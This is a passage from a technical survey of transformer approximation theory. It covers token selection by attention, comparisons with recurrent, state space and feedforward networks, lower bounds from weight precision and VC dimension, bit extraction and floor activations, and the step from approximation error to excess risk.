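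The first block computes the importance of every token, and each later block extracts one token, in order of importance. Softmax with large scores selects the most important token, but it would select the same token again in the next block. To prevent this, each position has its own code vector, and the head that extracts a token also copies that token's code into a memory. The next query subtracts slightly more than 2 from the score of any token whose code is in the memory. Suppose the importances are 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3. After the first extraction, the scores are about −1.2, 0.4 and −0.3, so the second token is selected next. After the second extraction, they are about −1.2, −1.7 and −0.3, so the third token is selected.

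The codes can be short because they need to be only nearly orthogonal. A million exactly orthogonal codes would need a million entries each, but if inner products of up to 0.1 are acceptable, random codes need only about 5,800. This length grows with the logarithm of the number of positions. The number of blocks grows like a power of log(1/ε), and the total number of parameters is again about $\varepsilon^{-1/\bar\beta}$.

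### Estimation without a penalty for length

For the empirical risk minimiser in a sparse class of such networks, Takakura and Suzuki bound the excess risk by

$$m^{-2\bar\beta/(2\bar\beta+1)}$$

times a power of log m. With D equally smooth coordinates, $\bar\beta=\beta/D$ and this is the minimax rate for a Hölder class. The piecewise smooth class has the same rate with a higher power of log m and an extra factor of $(\log V)^3$, so the window can grow like a power of m without changing the exponent.

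The metric entropy of the network class does not grow with the input length, so neither does the estimation error. The same weights act at every position and the positional encoding is fixed, so a longer input adds no trainable parameters. The attention weights also sum to one, so averaging over more tokens does not make the result larger or more sensitive to the trained weights.

The logarithms make the bound uninformative at realistic sample sizes. The exponent of log m is always above 6, and for a million samples $(\log m)^6$ is already about 7 million. Since the main factor is at least 1/m, the product exceeds 6.9 for every smoothness, before including the unspecified constant.

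Takakura and Suzuki test the sparsity assumption on two photographs of zebras, which a pretrained vision transformer divides into 196 patches. They mask one patch at a time, always choosing the one whose removal leaves the predicted probability of the correct class highest. The probability stays high with about 90% of the patches masked, and the remaining patches are in different places in the two images. This shows that a small set of patches can be enough for classification, but because the procedure searches for the most favourable masks, it does not show that the other patches have little effect.

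Attention is not necessary for this rate either. A state space model mixes tokens through a convolution whose weights do not depend on the input, so it needs less computation than attention on long sequences. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (Nishikawa and Suzuki, 2024) proves that such a convolution, with feedforward layers before and after it, can pick out the token whose key best matches a query. The paper obtains the same exponent as Takakura and Suzuki on a one-directional version of the piecewise smooth class. Its bound contains $(\log V)^{13}$ instead of $(\log V)^3$, which makes that factor about 250 million times larger at V = 1,000. Both are upper bounds, so the gap may come from the proofs and not from the networks.

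### Comparing tokens in pairs

Another way to isolate the role of attention is to ask how complicated the comparison between two tokens has to be. Jiang and Li (2023), in *Approximation Rate of the Transformer Architecture for Sequence Modeling*, write the target's output at position j as

$$y_j = G\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{ij}\,v(x_i)\Big),\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{\rho(x_j,x_i)}}{\sum_k e^{\rho(x_j,x_k)}} .$$

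The function ρ scores pairs of tokens, while v and G act on single vectors. This is an idealised transformer with one layer, one head and no residual connections. In the real network, feedforward layers approximate v and G, and inner products of queries and keys approximate ρ.

Every continuous target has this form once positional encoding makes the tokens distinct. For example, attention can gather the whole input with nearly equal weights, much as in Lai and Sun's copying step, and G can compute the target from the result. Because the form alone does not restrict the target, a rate requires a representation in which all three functions are simple.

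For ρ, the relevant measure of simplicity comes from a version of the singular value decomposition of a matrix:

$$\rho(u,u')=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\sigma_k\,\phi_k(u)\,\psi_k(u'),\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge0,$$

where the $\phi_k$ are orthonormal functions, as are the $\psi_k$. A head of size S computes an inner product of two vectors of length S, which is a sum of S such products. The best it can do in mean square is to reproduce the first S terms, leaving a squared error of $\sum_{k>S}\sigma_k^2$.

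Suppose that $\sigma_k\le Ck^{-\gamma}$ with γ > 1/2, and that feedforward networks of size M approximate the functions involved with error of order $M^{-r}$. The theorem bounds the average error, summed over positions, by

$$T^2C_0\left(\frac{C_1}{S^{2\gamma-1}}+\frac{C_2(S)\,S^{r+1}}{M^{r}}\right).$$

The constant $C_0$ reflects the size and steepness of the target's components, $C_1$ the size of the singular values, and $C_2(S)$ how hard it is to approximate G, v and the first S pairs $\phi_k,\psi_k$. A larger head reduces the first term but means the feedforward part must approximate more functions, which increases the second. Both terms vanish only if M grows fast enough relative to S.

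The exponent 2γ − 1 is too large for this measure of error, because the proof inserts the squared error $\sum_{k>S}\sigma_k^2$, which is of order $S^{-(2\gamma-1)}$, into a bound on the error itself. Taking the square root gives $S^{-(\gamma-1/2)}$, so for γ = 1, halving this term takes a head four times as large rather than twice. Jiang and Li also train small transformers on synthetic targets with known singular values and find that the training error follows the slope 2γ − 1, which matches the corrected bound for squared error.

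An easy target has a ρ with only a few terms, but how complicated a target looks can depend on how it is represented. In one of Jiang and Li's examples, the target is to find, for each point in one set, the nearest point in another. They use minus the distance as the score, but minus the squared distance selects the same point. Softmax cancels the $-\|u\|^2$ term of the squared score, which leaves $2\langle u,u'\rangle-\|u'\|^2$. For points in the plane, this has only three terms, so a head of size 3 is enough.

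The evidence for such a simple structure in real images is weak. Jiang and Li trained vision transformers on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with head sizes $S$ from 1 to 64 and found that the training error fell like $S^{-0.27}$. They take this as a sign of low-rank structure, but at that rate a head 64 times larger reduces the error only by a factor of three.

The number of heads can matter as well as their size. Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* that, in one nonlinear setting, transformers with enough heads approximate the target efficiently, but with too few heads the number of parameters must grow at least like $\varepsilon^{-cT}$ for some constant c. They also show that a single head with an embedding length of order T can memorise the whole input, leaving all of the approximation to the feedforward part.

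### Comparison with recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads tokens in order and keeps a summary of them in a hidden state. The linear version works well when the influence of earlier inputs fades exponentially. Jiang and Li prove that a fixed permutation of the input positions leaves their complexity measures for transformers unchanged. They also prove that it can take a target outside the recurrent network's class, because an output may then depend on tokens that the network has not yet read. By contrast, replacing each input with a weighted sum of nearby inputs does not worsen their bound on the recurrent network's complexity, but it can add terms to ρ.

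They tested this on sequences of 32 numbers, where each output is a sum of past inputs with exponentially decaying weights. The mean squared errors were:

| Target | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $1.0\times10^{-7}$ | $2.2\times10^{-5}$ |
| Positions permuted | $3.6\times10^{-2}$ | $2.5\times10^{-5}$ |
| Nearby inputs mixed | $1.6\times10^{-7}$ | $2.4\times10^{-4}$ |

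On the original task, the recurrent network is about 200 times more accurate. It fails after the permutation partly because it processes the input in only one direction. A bidirectional network would at least have access to the later tokens.

### Finding one relevant token

Neither comparison establishes that softmax itself is useful. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, study a task designed to test this, which they call single-location regression. Each input has T random tokens with d features. The label is

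$$Y=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\langle x_{i^*},v^*\rangle+\text{noise},$$

where the relevant position $i^*$ changes from one input to the next and the predictor does not observe it. A hidden direction $k^*$ provides the clue. In the "spiked" version, the relevant token is shifted along $k^*$, with signal strength ν. In the "max" version, tokens with larger projections on $k^*$ are more likely to be relevant, and as ν grows the relevant token becomes the one with the largest projection.

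The model is a single attention head with two trainable vectors, $k$ for the scores and $v$ for the values. With softmax weights, it reaches the Bayes risk, the lowest expected squared error that any predictor can achieve, even one that knows $k^*$ and $v^*$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that token $i$ is relevant, given the input, is proportional to $e^{c\chi_i}$, where $\chi_i$ is the token's projection on $k^*$ and $c$ depends on $\nu$. These probabilities are therefore softmax weights. The best prediction is the average of the tokens' values weighted by these probabilities, which the head computes when $k = ck^*$ and $v = v^*$.

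Linear attention replaces the softmax weights with $1+\chi_i$, which need not be positive or sum to one. In the spiked version without noise, its lowest risk is

$$\frac{T(T-1)}{T^2+\nu(T-1)},$$

on a scale where always predicting zero has risk 1. At T = 10 and ν = 100 this is 0.09, but at T = 1,000 it is 0.91. For fixed T and large ν, the risk decreases like T/ν (the paper's approximation, $T/((T-1)\nu)$, agrees with its own formula only for T = 2), whereas the softmax risk decreases exponentially in ν. In the max version with ν → ∞, softmax has risk zero, and linear attention has risk 0.66 for ten tokens and 0.93 for a hundred. The formulas for linear attention assume that k and v do not mix the two hidden directions. Duranthon and colleagues support this assumption with an analysis of gradient descent but do not prove that no better solution exists elsewhere.

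Normalisation helps even when nothing in the tokens indicates which one matters. If the input length is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, the best softmax predictor is a plain average, with risk 0.39. Linear attention has risk 0.50 because it cannot adjust its total weight to the length. Other activation functions have risks between these two values in numerical tests.

For finite samples, Duranthon and colleagues let m and d grow together with m/d fixed. They predict the test error of the regularised empirical risk minimiser using the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Softmax no longer attains the best possible error, but the gap shrinks as m/d grows. It is also more accurate than linear attention in every setting they tested. Results from direct training with random starting points agree closely with the predictions. These tests use sequences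 of three tokens and regularisation tuned to minimise the test error.

The task favours softmax by design, since its hidden position follows a softmax distribution. Still, Duranthon and colleagues cite a comparison of language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters in which softmax models were consistently better at retrieving a fact from a long text. On general language tasks, they performed similarly to models with other forms of attention or state space layers.

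Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, prove that these architectures need different numbers of samples when the input itself lists the q positions that matter for each output. For inputs of T tokens with d features each, a one-layer transformer with q heads needs a number of samples that depends on T only through logarithms, while recurrent networks need at least a power of T. Feedforward networks need about D = dT samples, even if they are infinitely wide and the same single position matters for every output. In this single-position case, with m samples and a linear target of variance 1, their worst-case risk is at least 1 − m/D. With 1,000 tokens of ten features each and 5,000 samples, this bound is 1/2.

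This bound applies to feedforward networks trained with weight decay or chosen for their small weights, but not to every way of fitting a feedforward network. Both methods make each row of the first weight matrix a combination of the m training inputs, so the network can use only m of the D directions in the input. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* that gradient descent finds the transformer solution for a closely related selection task.

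### Why a Hölder rate cannot show such an advantage

A function in a Hölder class can depend equally on all D coordinates, so ignoring any token can lose information. Feedforward networks already attain the minimax rate for this class up to logarithmic factors, as they do for compositional functions, so transformers cannot achieve a better exponent over the whole class. Attention may still be useful for other targets.

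Many selection tasks, such as the max version of single-location regression with ν → ∞, are not in the Hölder class because their output jumps where two tokens tie. Away from ties, the target depends on only one token at a time, but a Hölder condition does not capture this.

Proving that transformers have an advantage requires an upper bound for transformers and a lower bound for a competitor on the same class of functions. Takakura and Suzuki prove only the upper bound, and state space models attain the same exponent. Duranthon and colleagues prove both bounds, but their competitor is only a single head of linear attention. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also prove both, but their competitors are only recurrent networks and feedforward networks fitted in particular ways.

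## Lower bounds on network size and the role of weight precision

The transformers that approximate Hölder functions by tables, local polynomials or softmax averages all have about $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$ parameters. Whether far fewer would suffice depends on the precision of the weights. With a moderate number of bits per weight, $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$ is essentially the smallest possible size for any kind of network. Much smaller networks exist if the weights can be arbitrary real numbers, because the digits of a single weight can then encode a large part of a table of function values.

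### Counting the functions a network can represent

A network with N weights of b bits each has $2^{Nb}$ possible weight settings, so it can represent at most $2^{Nb}$ functions.

A Hölder class contains many functions that are far apart. We can build them from bumps on a grid with cells of side h, as in the derivation of the minimax rate, but with each bump pointing either up or down. For β = C = 1, we can take the height of the bump at x to be the distance from x to the boundary of its cell, so that each bump peaks at h/2. Each pattern of ups and downs gives a different function in the class, for a total of $2^{h^{-D}}$ functions. Any two of these functions differ by h at the centre of at least one cell. If h is greater than 2ε, no network can be within ε of both, so each function needs its own setting of the weights, and Nb must be at least $h^{-D}$.

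For other values of β, the bumps have height of order $h^\beta$. Setting this height to order ε gives the counting bound

$$Nb \;\ge\; c\,\varepsilon^{-D/\beta},$$

where c does not depend on ε. The right-hand side has the same order as the metric entropy of the class at radius ε. The bound also holds for average error, with a smaller c, because exponentially many of the patterns differ from one another in a fixed fraction of the cells.

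For Lipschitz functions of four variables with C = 1, the lower bound is 256 bits for an error of 0.1 and 5.8 million bits for an error of 0.01. A table with ten cells per side achieves an error of 0.1 with 10,000 stored numbers, so there is room to improve the constants but not the exponent.

Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei (2024) explain in *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* that if every function in a class can be approximated by some network, then storing that network's weights compresses the function, and no compression scheme can use fewer bits than the entropy of the class allows. Mao and Xu (2026) add in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* that this limit is exact: with n bits, the smallest possible worst-case error is the smallest radius at which 2ⁿ balls can cover the class.

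The bound needs a small correction for sparse classes, because the positions of the nonzero weights also carry information. If the number of available weights is a power of 1/ε, recording a position takes order log(1/ε) bits.

The argument does not depend on the architecture, so attention cannot improve the exponent as long as precision is limited. A network with order $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$ weights, each using order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

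### How many bits the constructions need

Suppose no weight exceeds B, and a unit change in the weights changes the output by at most Λ. Rounding every weight to a multiple of ε/Λ then changes the output by less than ε. Each weight has about 2BΛ/ε possible values, which takes about

$$b = \log_2\!\Big(\frac{2B\Lambda}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

bits. If B and Λ are both powers of 1/ε, then b is of order log(1/ε). Mao and Xu apply a rule of this kind to polynomials, finite elements, kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, and find that order log N bits per parameter are enough for all of them.

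Shi and Liao's transformer also passes this test. It has only two blocks, and its largest weight grows at most like $\varepsilon^{-2D/\beta}\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so Λ also grows like a power of 1/ε. If we ignore the constant in the bound, an integer that large has 56 binary digits for D = 4, β = 1 and ε = 0.01.

Lai and Sun's network is deeper, with order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ layers. Each layer can multiply the sensitivity by a power of $1/\varepsilon$, so the rule gives order $(\log(1/\varepsilon))^2$ bits per weight. For $D = 4$, $\beta = 2$ and a mean squared error at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound on its weights is of order $10^{64}$, but a number of that size has only 213 binary digits. Both constructions are optimal up to logarithmic factors.

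The contextual codes of He and colleagues are another matter. The guaranteed distance between two codes is only of order

$$\exp\!\big(-T^6 h^{-(4D+1)}\big),$$

up to logarithmic factors. The lookup layers must place thresholds between codes this close together, so their weights need about $T^6h^{-(4D+1)}$ bits. In terms of the error, this is $\varepsilon^{-(4D+1)/\beta}$ bits per weight, and the whole network needs about $\varepsilon^{-(5D+1)/\beta}$ bits, where the counting bound asks for $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$.

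For two tokens with two features each and ten cells per side, the ways of identifying a cell compare as follows:

| Code for the cell | Size and spacing | Bits to tell two codes apart |
|---|---|---|
| Whole number, from a linear map | below 20,000, spacing 1 | 15 |
| Lai and Sun | up to order $10^{26}$, spacing 2 | 86 |
| He and colleagues | bounded, spacing of order $\exp(-6.4\times10^{18})$ | $9\times10^{18}$ |

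In the last entry, storing a single number takes more than an exabyte, in a network whose table has 20,000 entries. This figure is based on a guaranteed minimum distance, and the true distances may be much larger. Any construction that relies on the same guarantee has the same problem, including the fixed-depth table with narrow spikes.

The need for high weight precision comes from the softmax head that assigns these codes, not from attention in general. With the whole-number codes in the first row of the table, the lookup layers should need only on the order of log(1/ε) bits per weight.

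### Weights with unlimited precision

If the weights are real numbers, a network has infinitely many possible settings, so the counting argument gives no bound. The lower bound instead uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way.

The same bumps also give a lower bound on the VC dimension. Suppose every bump has height greater than ε and, for every pattern of upward and downward bumps, the class contains a network within ε of that pattern at every point. The network's output is then positive at the centre of each upward bump and negative at the centre of each downward one. The class can therefore label the centres in every possible way, so its VC dimension must be at least of order $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$.

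He and colleagues measure average error, and a network with small average error can still be wrong at any particular centre. The conclusion still holds, but the proof needs one more step, which is to move all the centres together by a small random shift. For at least one shift, at least half of the patterns are correct at all but a small fraction of the points. These patterns still give exponentially many different labellings, more than a class of much smaller VC dimension can produce.

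To turn this into a bound on the number of blocks, He and colleagues use a theorem from Anthony and Bartlett's textbook on neural network learning. If a program computes the class with N real parameters and at most t operations, which may be arithmetic steps, comparisons or exponentials, then

$$\mathrm{VC} \;\le\; t^2N\big(N+19\log_2(9N)\big).$$

In a transformer of fixed width, both t and N are proportional to the number of blocks K. The VC dimension is therefore at most of order $K^4$, and so

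$$K \;\ge\; c\,\varepsilon^{-D/(4\beta)}.$$

Their construction uses on the order of $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$ blocks. Ignoring constants, for D = 4, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is 100, while the construction uses 100 million blocks.

The lower bound is even less informative once constants are included. A block in their construction for D = 4 has 50 parameters and takes well over 100 operations. Even if a block took only 100, the theorem would require at least one block for ε = 0.01 and seven for ε = 0.001. The bound also depends on the width staying fixed, since the same paper shows that six blocks are enough if their width is unrestricted.

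### Narrowing the gap

Part of the gap comes from the construction. Yarotsky proved in 2018 that ReLU networks of constant width need depth of only order $\varepsilon^{-D/(2\beta)}$ if their weights can be arbitrary real numbers. By Lai and Sun's copying lemma, a fixed-width softmax transformer with one active attention layer can imitate such a network, so order $\varepsilon^{-D/(2\beta)}$ blocks are enough. In the example, this reduces the upper end of the range from 100 million to 10,000.

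The rest of the gap comes from the bound on the VC dimension. He and colleagues point out that a fixed-width transformer contains the ReLU networks of the same depth, whose VC dimension is at least of order $K^2$. An argument based on VC dimension therefore cannot prove a lower bound stronger than $K\ge c\,\varepsilon^{-D/(2\beta)}$, and the improved construction already achieves this size.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, prove almost exactly this for hard attention. For a transformer of depth K with N real weights and T tokens, they show that the VC dimension is at most of order

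$$K N\log(TN),$$

and that some architectures reach order $KN\log(TN/K)$. Their networks have ReLU feedforward layers and may have residual connections, but no layer normalisation.

The upper bound comes from counting the possible outcomes of the comparisons in the network. Hard attention selects the token with the highest score, and a ReLU unit passes on its input only if it is positive. Once the outcomes of all these comparisons are fixed, the output is a polynomial in the weights, and Warren's theorem limits the number of sign patterns that a set of polynomials can produce. Each head compares every pair of tokens for every query, which takes on the order of $T^3$ comparisons, but this number enters the bound only through its logarithm.

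The proof of the lower bound uses attention to retrieve tokens. When T = 9, for example, eight of the tokens can hold the eight possible patterns of three labels. A weight determines which token the head retrieves, so a single retrieval sets three labels. In general, a retrieval sets about log₂T labels. Repeating it in every layer, for many groups of inputs, gives the factor KN.

A ReLU network of the same size has VC dimension at most of order KN log N, so this result shows that hard attention only replaces log N with log(TN) in the bound. For a million weights and a thousand tokens, this increases the logarithmic factor by 50%.

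When the width is fixed, N is proportional to K and the bound is of order $K^2\log K$. A hard-attention transformer of fixed width therefore needs $\varepsilon^{-D/(2\beta)}$ blocks, up to logarithms, and that many are sufficient because hard attention with tied scores can do the averaging in the copying lemma. When the number of blocks is fixed, N must be at least of order $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$, up to a logarithm, even for real weights, so unlimited precision reduces the number of parameters needed only if the network is deep enough.

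Yang and colleagues exclude softmax because it can imitate the logistic function, for which the known bounds on the VC dimension are much weaker. In *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) cover softmax transformers with any fixed number of layers, with or without layer normalisation. They prove that the VC dimension is at most of order $T^4$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, and construct a transformer for which it is at least of order $T$.

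For Hölder functions, however, T stays fixed and the network grows. The constant in front of $T^4$ depends on the network, so the theorem as stated gives no bound in terms of K. Tracking K through the proof appears to give $K^4$ again, because the bound contains the square of the number of exponentials in a system of equations. For fixed width, this number is of order $K^2$, since each block contributes exponentials to each equation and there can be as many equations as parameters.

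The same calculation gives about $K^2$ if only a fixed number of attention layers are active, as in the construction of He and colleagues. This closes the gap up to logarithmic factors, so uncertainty remains only for transformers that use softmax in a growing number of blocks. The following table gives the number of blocks for a transformer of fixed width, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

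| Weights | Attention | Blocks needed | Blocks sufficient | Example: D = 4, β = 1, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order log(1/ε) bits | any | $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$ | $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$ | 100 million |
| Real numbers | hard | $\varepsilon^{-D/(2\beta)}$ | $\varepsilon^{-D/(2\beta)}$ | 10,000 |
| Real numbers | softmax in a fixed number of blocks | $\varepsilon^{-D/(2\beta)}$ | $\varepsilon^{-D/(2\beta)}$ | 10,000 |
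| Real numbers | softmax in every block | $\varepsilon^{-D/(4\beta)}$ | $\varepsilon^{-D/(2\beta)}$ | between 100 and 10,000 |

### Storing a table in the digits of a weight

A network with 10,000 blocks can replace a table with 100 million entries by using bit extraction, a technique researchers first used to prove lower bounds on the VC dimension of ReLU networks.

Suppose we want to store the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 in one weight. We can write them as the binary number 0.1011, which is 0.6875 in decimal. To read them back, a network doubles the number, which gives 1.375. The whole part is the first bit, 1, and the network keeps the remainder, 0.375. Doubling again gives 0.75, so the second bit is 0. Doubling 0.75 gives 1.5, so the third bit is 1, and doubling the remainder, 0.5, gives 1, so the fourth bit is also 1. Each bit takes a fixed number of layers, so a network with on the order of K layers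 can read K bits from one weight.

One or two bits per cell are enough to describe a Hölder function f with β at most 1. Suppose the cells are numbered so that consecutive ones are neighbours, and the value of f in each cell is rounded to a multiple of ε. If the cells are small enough, the rounded value changes by at most one step from one cell to the next, so the network only needs to record whether it goes up, goes down or stays the same. The network divides the cells into K groups of K cells. For each group it stores a starting value and one long number that encodes all the changes. About K layers find the right group, and another K read the changes and add them up. The network thus covers $K^2$ cells with on the order of K layers, and setting $K^2=\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$ gives $K=\varepsilon^{-D/(2\beta)}$.

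None of this evades the counting bound. There are order K weights with order K bits each, so the total is still $K^2=\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$ bits.

ReLU networks are continuous, so they cannot jump from 0 to 1. With n binary digits, the strings 1, 0, …, 0 and 0, 1, …, 1 give numbers $2^{-n}$ apart, although their first bits differ. A network that outputs the first bit must therefore have a slope of at least $2^n$, and in earlier constructions the weights grew exponentially with depth. Ou and colleagues avoid the steep slope by reading the bits as base-3 digits, so the digit 2 never appears. Numbers whose first digit is 0 are then at most 1/6, while those whose first digit is 1 are at least 1/3. A ramp with slope 9 can rise from 0 to 1 between these two values, regardless of the string's length.

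ReLU networks of width W and depth L, with no weight larger than 1, can approximate Lipschitz functions of one variable with an error at every point of at most order $1/(W^2L^2\log W)$. A bound on the size of the weights therefore does not limit how much the network can store, because these small weights have many digits.

### How much precision is useful

Ou and colleagues also determine how the best possible error depends on the number b of binary digits after the point, for Lipschitz functions on [0,1]. It cannot be smaller than a constant times any of the following:

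- $1/(W^2Lb)$, by the counting bound, since the network has order $W^2L$ weights.
- $1/\big(W^2L^2(\log W+\log L)\big)$, by the VC dimension of ReLU networks, whatever the precision.
- $2^{-Lb}$, because the output at x = 1 is always a multiple of $2^{-Lb}$ and a constant target can lie halfway between two multiples.

They then construct networks that match the largest of these bounds, up to constants and in one case a logarithm. This divides the values of b into three ranges. When b is below order (log W)/L, precision limits the accuracy, and the error falls exponentially as b grows. This range is empty unless the width is at least exponential in the depth. When b is between order (log W)/L and order L log W, the error is of order $1/(W^2Lb)$, so doubling the precision halves the error, as doubling the depth would. Above order L log W, more digits do not help.

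Deep networks can use far more precision than shallow ones of the same size. Up to constants, a network of width 10 and depth 100 has about 10,000 weights and can use about 330 digits in each. A network of width 50 and depth 4 has the same number of weights but can use only about 23 digits in each.

In the middle range, the total number of bits is within a constant factor of the minimum. Ou and colleagues also show how to trade weight precision for network size. A network with kb-digit weights can always be rewritten as one with b-digit weights that computes exactly the same function. The new network is 16 times as wide and k + 2 times as deep, and the bound on its storage increases by a factor of at most 768.

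These theorems concern ReLU networks with one input, although Ou and colleagues say that they extend readily to several inputs. Transformers contain such networks by the copying lemma, so the constructions also apply to transformers. The limit on useful precision applies to transformers only where a similar VC dimension bound exists, as it does for hard attention.

Dooley and colleagues prove a related limit for softmax transformers. A fixed, trained transformer receives a real number between 0 and 1 as the first token of an input of length $T$. If $k$ grows faster than $T^4$, the transformer cannot return the number's $k$-th binary digit once $T$ is large enough. Even with infinite precision, a transformer of fixed size can therefore extract only limited information from a number.

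Trained networks probably store very little in the last digits of their weights. Rounding would erase a table stored there, yet Dooley and colleagues note that engineers routinely round the weights of language models to fewer bits after training without a catastrophic loss of accuracy.

### Floor activations and the curse of dimensionality

Neither the counting argument nor the VC bounds rule out networks with very few parameters if the weights are real numbers and the network uses an operation that extracts their digits more efficiently than ReLU. *Transformers Can Overcome the Curse of Dimensionality* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses the floor function, which rounds a number down to the nearest whole number. Because the floor function is discontinuous, it can extract a digit exactly, without the ramp that a continuous ReLU network needs in place of a jump.

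Their transformer has one single-head softmax attention layer between two feedforward parts without residual connections. It approximates every Hölder function with β at most 1 to within ε at every point. The design follows the Kolmogorov–Arnold construction, but uses the floor function to extract the binary digits of each coordinate exactly. After attention sums the tokens' contributions, the last feedforward part maps an integer that identifies the cell to the corresponding value of f.

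All the savings are in this last step. The part has depth 7D − 2 and width of order $\varepsilon^{-2/\beta}\log(1/\varepsilon)$, because its width grows only like the D-th root of the length of the table. Jiao and colleagues give the total number of parameters as

$$N = O\big(\varepsilon^{-4/\beta}\log^3(1/\varepsilon)\big).$$

The exponent does not depend on D. It is worse than the exponent for an ordinary table when D is below 4, but for D = 100 and β = 1 it is 4 instead of 100.

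The counting bound shows that the table is stored in the bits of the weights. The bound holds for any activation function, so each weight must have at least about $\varepsilon^{-(D-4)/\beta}$ bits, up to logarithms. For ten tokens with ten features each, β = 1, a Hölder constant of 1, targets with values between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, the theorem gives the last part of the network a depth of 698 and a width of 100,100, or about $7\times10^{12}$ weights if we count every entry. The bump argument requires $4^{100}$ bits in total, about $1.6\times10^{60}$, so each weight needs more than $10^{47}$ bits on average.

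More activation functions make the result stranger. If the last part may also use the sine function, depth 3 and width 3d are enough for every ε. Mao and Xu give an example with just three parameters: functions of the form

$$\theta_1\cos\big(\theta_2\cos(\lfloor\theta_3x\rfloor)\big)$$

come as close as we like to any continuous function on [0,1]. The floor function divides the interval into steps numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The numbers cos 0, cos 1, cos 2, … have no linear relation with whole-number coefficients, so as θ₂ increases, the angles θ₂cos 0, θ₂cos 1, θ₂cos 2, … eventually come close to any list of angles we choose, up to full turns. A suitable θ₂ therefore holds the entire table, and θ₁ only sets the scale.

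A class of fixed size with this property has infinite VC dimension, because it can label any number of points in every possible way. This does not contradict the upper bounds on the VC dimension, which are proved only for networks without rounding. But the class can fit any training labels, so the usual bounds on the estimation error do not apply.

Mao and Xu conclude that approximation methods should be compared by the number of bits they use rather than by the number of parameters. They compare deep ReLU networks with polynomials on functions with square-integrable derivatives up to order r. A deep network with N parameters can have error $N^{-2r/D}$, while polynomials with N coefficients only reach $N^{-r/D}$. But the network's weights may be exponentially large in its depth, and the general rounding rule then requires order $N^2$ bits per weight. With $N_b$ bits in total, the network's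 error is of order $N_b^{-2r/(3D)}$, which is worse than the $(N_b/\log N_b)^{-r/D}$ that polynomials reach.

Mao and Xu's bit count for deep networks can be improved for Lipschitz functions of one variable, and they do not claim that it is optimal. For these functions, the small-weight networks of Ou and colleagues achieve an error of order $1/N_b$. Reducing the error tenfold takes about three times as many parameters and ten times as many bits, whereas Mao and Xu's general rule would require 32 times as many bits. Careful design thus removes the deep network's disadvantage in this case, but no design can use fewer bits than the entropy of the class requires.

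Transformers therefore overcome the curse of dimensionality in the number of parameters, but not in the amount of information those parameters must store. Jiao and colleagues assume only that the target is Hölder, and the storage needed for such a class grows like $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$ for every method. The saving in parameters is also not specific to transformers, since the attention layer in their construction only adds up the tokens' contributions, and earlier papers obtained similar results for feedforward networks with floor activations.

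For compositional functions, the saving in weights remains when we count bits, because the function class is smaller. Approximating the binary tree with Lipschitz steps takes only about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ nonzero weights, up to constants and logarithms. These weights are small and the depth is of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so each weight needs only about $(\log(1/\varepsilon))^2$ bits.

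## From approximation error to excess risk

Up to constants and logarithms, the excess risk of the empirical risk minimiser is at most

$$\varepsilon^2+\frac{\text{capacity}}{m},$$

where ε is the approximation error and the capacity is either the metric entropy of the network class or a bound on its VC dimension. Choosing the network size that makes the two terms equal turns an approximation rate into a regression rate.

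### Why the capacity is divided by m

The trade-off appears even without a network, if we estimate f with a table of N cells by averaging the labels in each cell. About m/N samples fall in each cell, so if the noise has variance σ², the average has variance of about σ²N/m. For a Lipschitz function of two variables, the squared approximation error is about 1/N. With m = 10,000, σ = 1 and constants ignored, 25 cells give a squared approximation error of 0.04 and a variance of 0.0025, while 400 cells give 0.0025 and 0.04. The sum is smallest with 100 cells, where both terms are 0.01.

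Networks do not compute separate averages, so they need a more general argument. Take a finite list of M predictors that includes f, and let g be one with excess risk v. On the training sample, the squared error of g exceeds that of f by about v, but Gaussian noise makes this gap fluctuate with standard deviation $2\sigma\sqrt{v/m}$. The chance that g looks at least as good as f is therefore at most about $e^{-mv/(8\sigma^2)}$. The chance that any of the M predictors with excess risk v or more does so is at most M times as large, which is small once v is well above

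$$\frac{8\sigma^2\log M}{m}.$$

For a million predictors, 10,000 samples and σ = 1, this threshold is 0.011. Squaring the number of predictors only doubles it.

A network class is infinite, but finitely many balls of radius ε cover it. Replacing each network by the centre of its ball adds an error of order ε², and log M becomes the metric entropy.

Statisticians call the rigorous version an oracle inequality, because it compares the fitted network with the best one in the class, which only an oracle who knew f could pick. Lai and Sun prove one for predictors clipped to the range from −B to B and Gaussian noise. With high probability, the excess risk is at most the sum of four terms:

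- 146 times the squared worst-case error of any network in the class
- $896B^2/3$ times the metric entropy at radius $m^{-\beta/(2\beta+D)}$, divided by m
- $\big(896B^2/3+2^{17}\sigma^2+20\big)\,m^{-2\beta/(2\beta+D)}$
- a noise term that combines the entropies at all smaller radii, and which is of lower order in their application.

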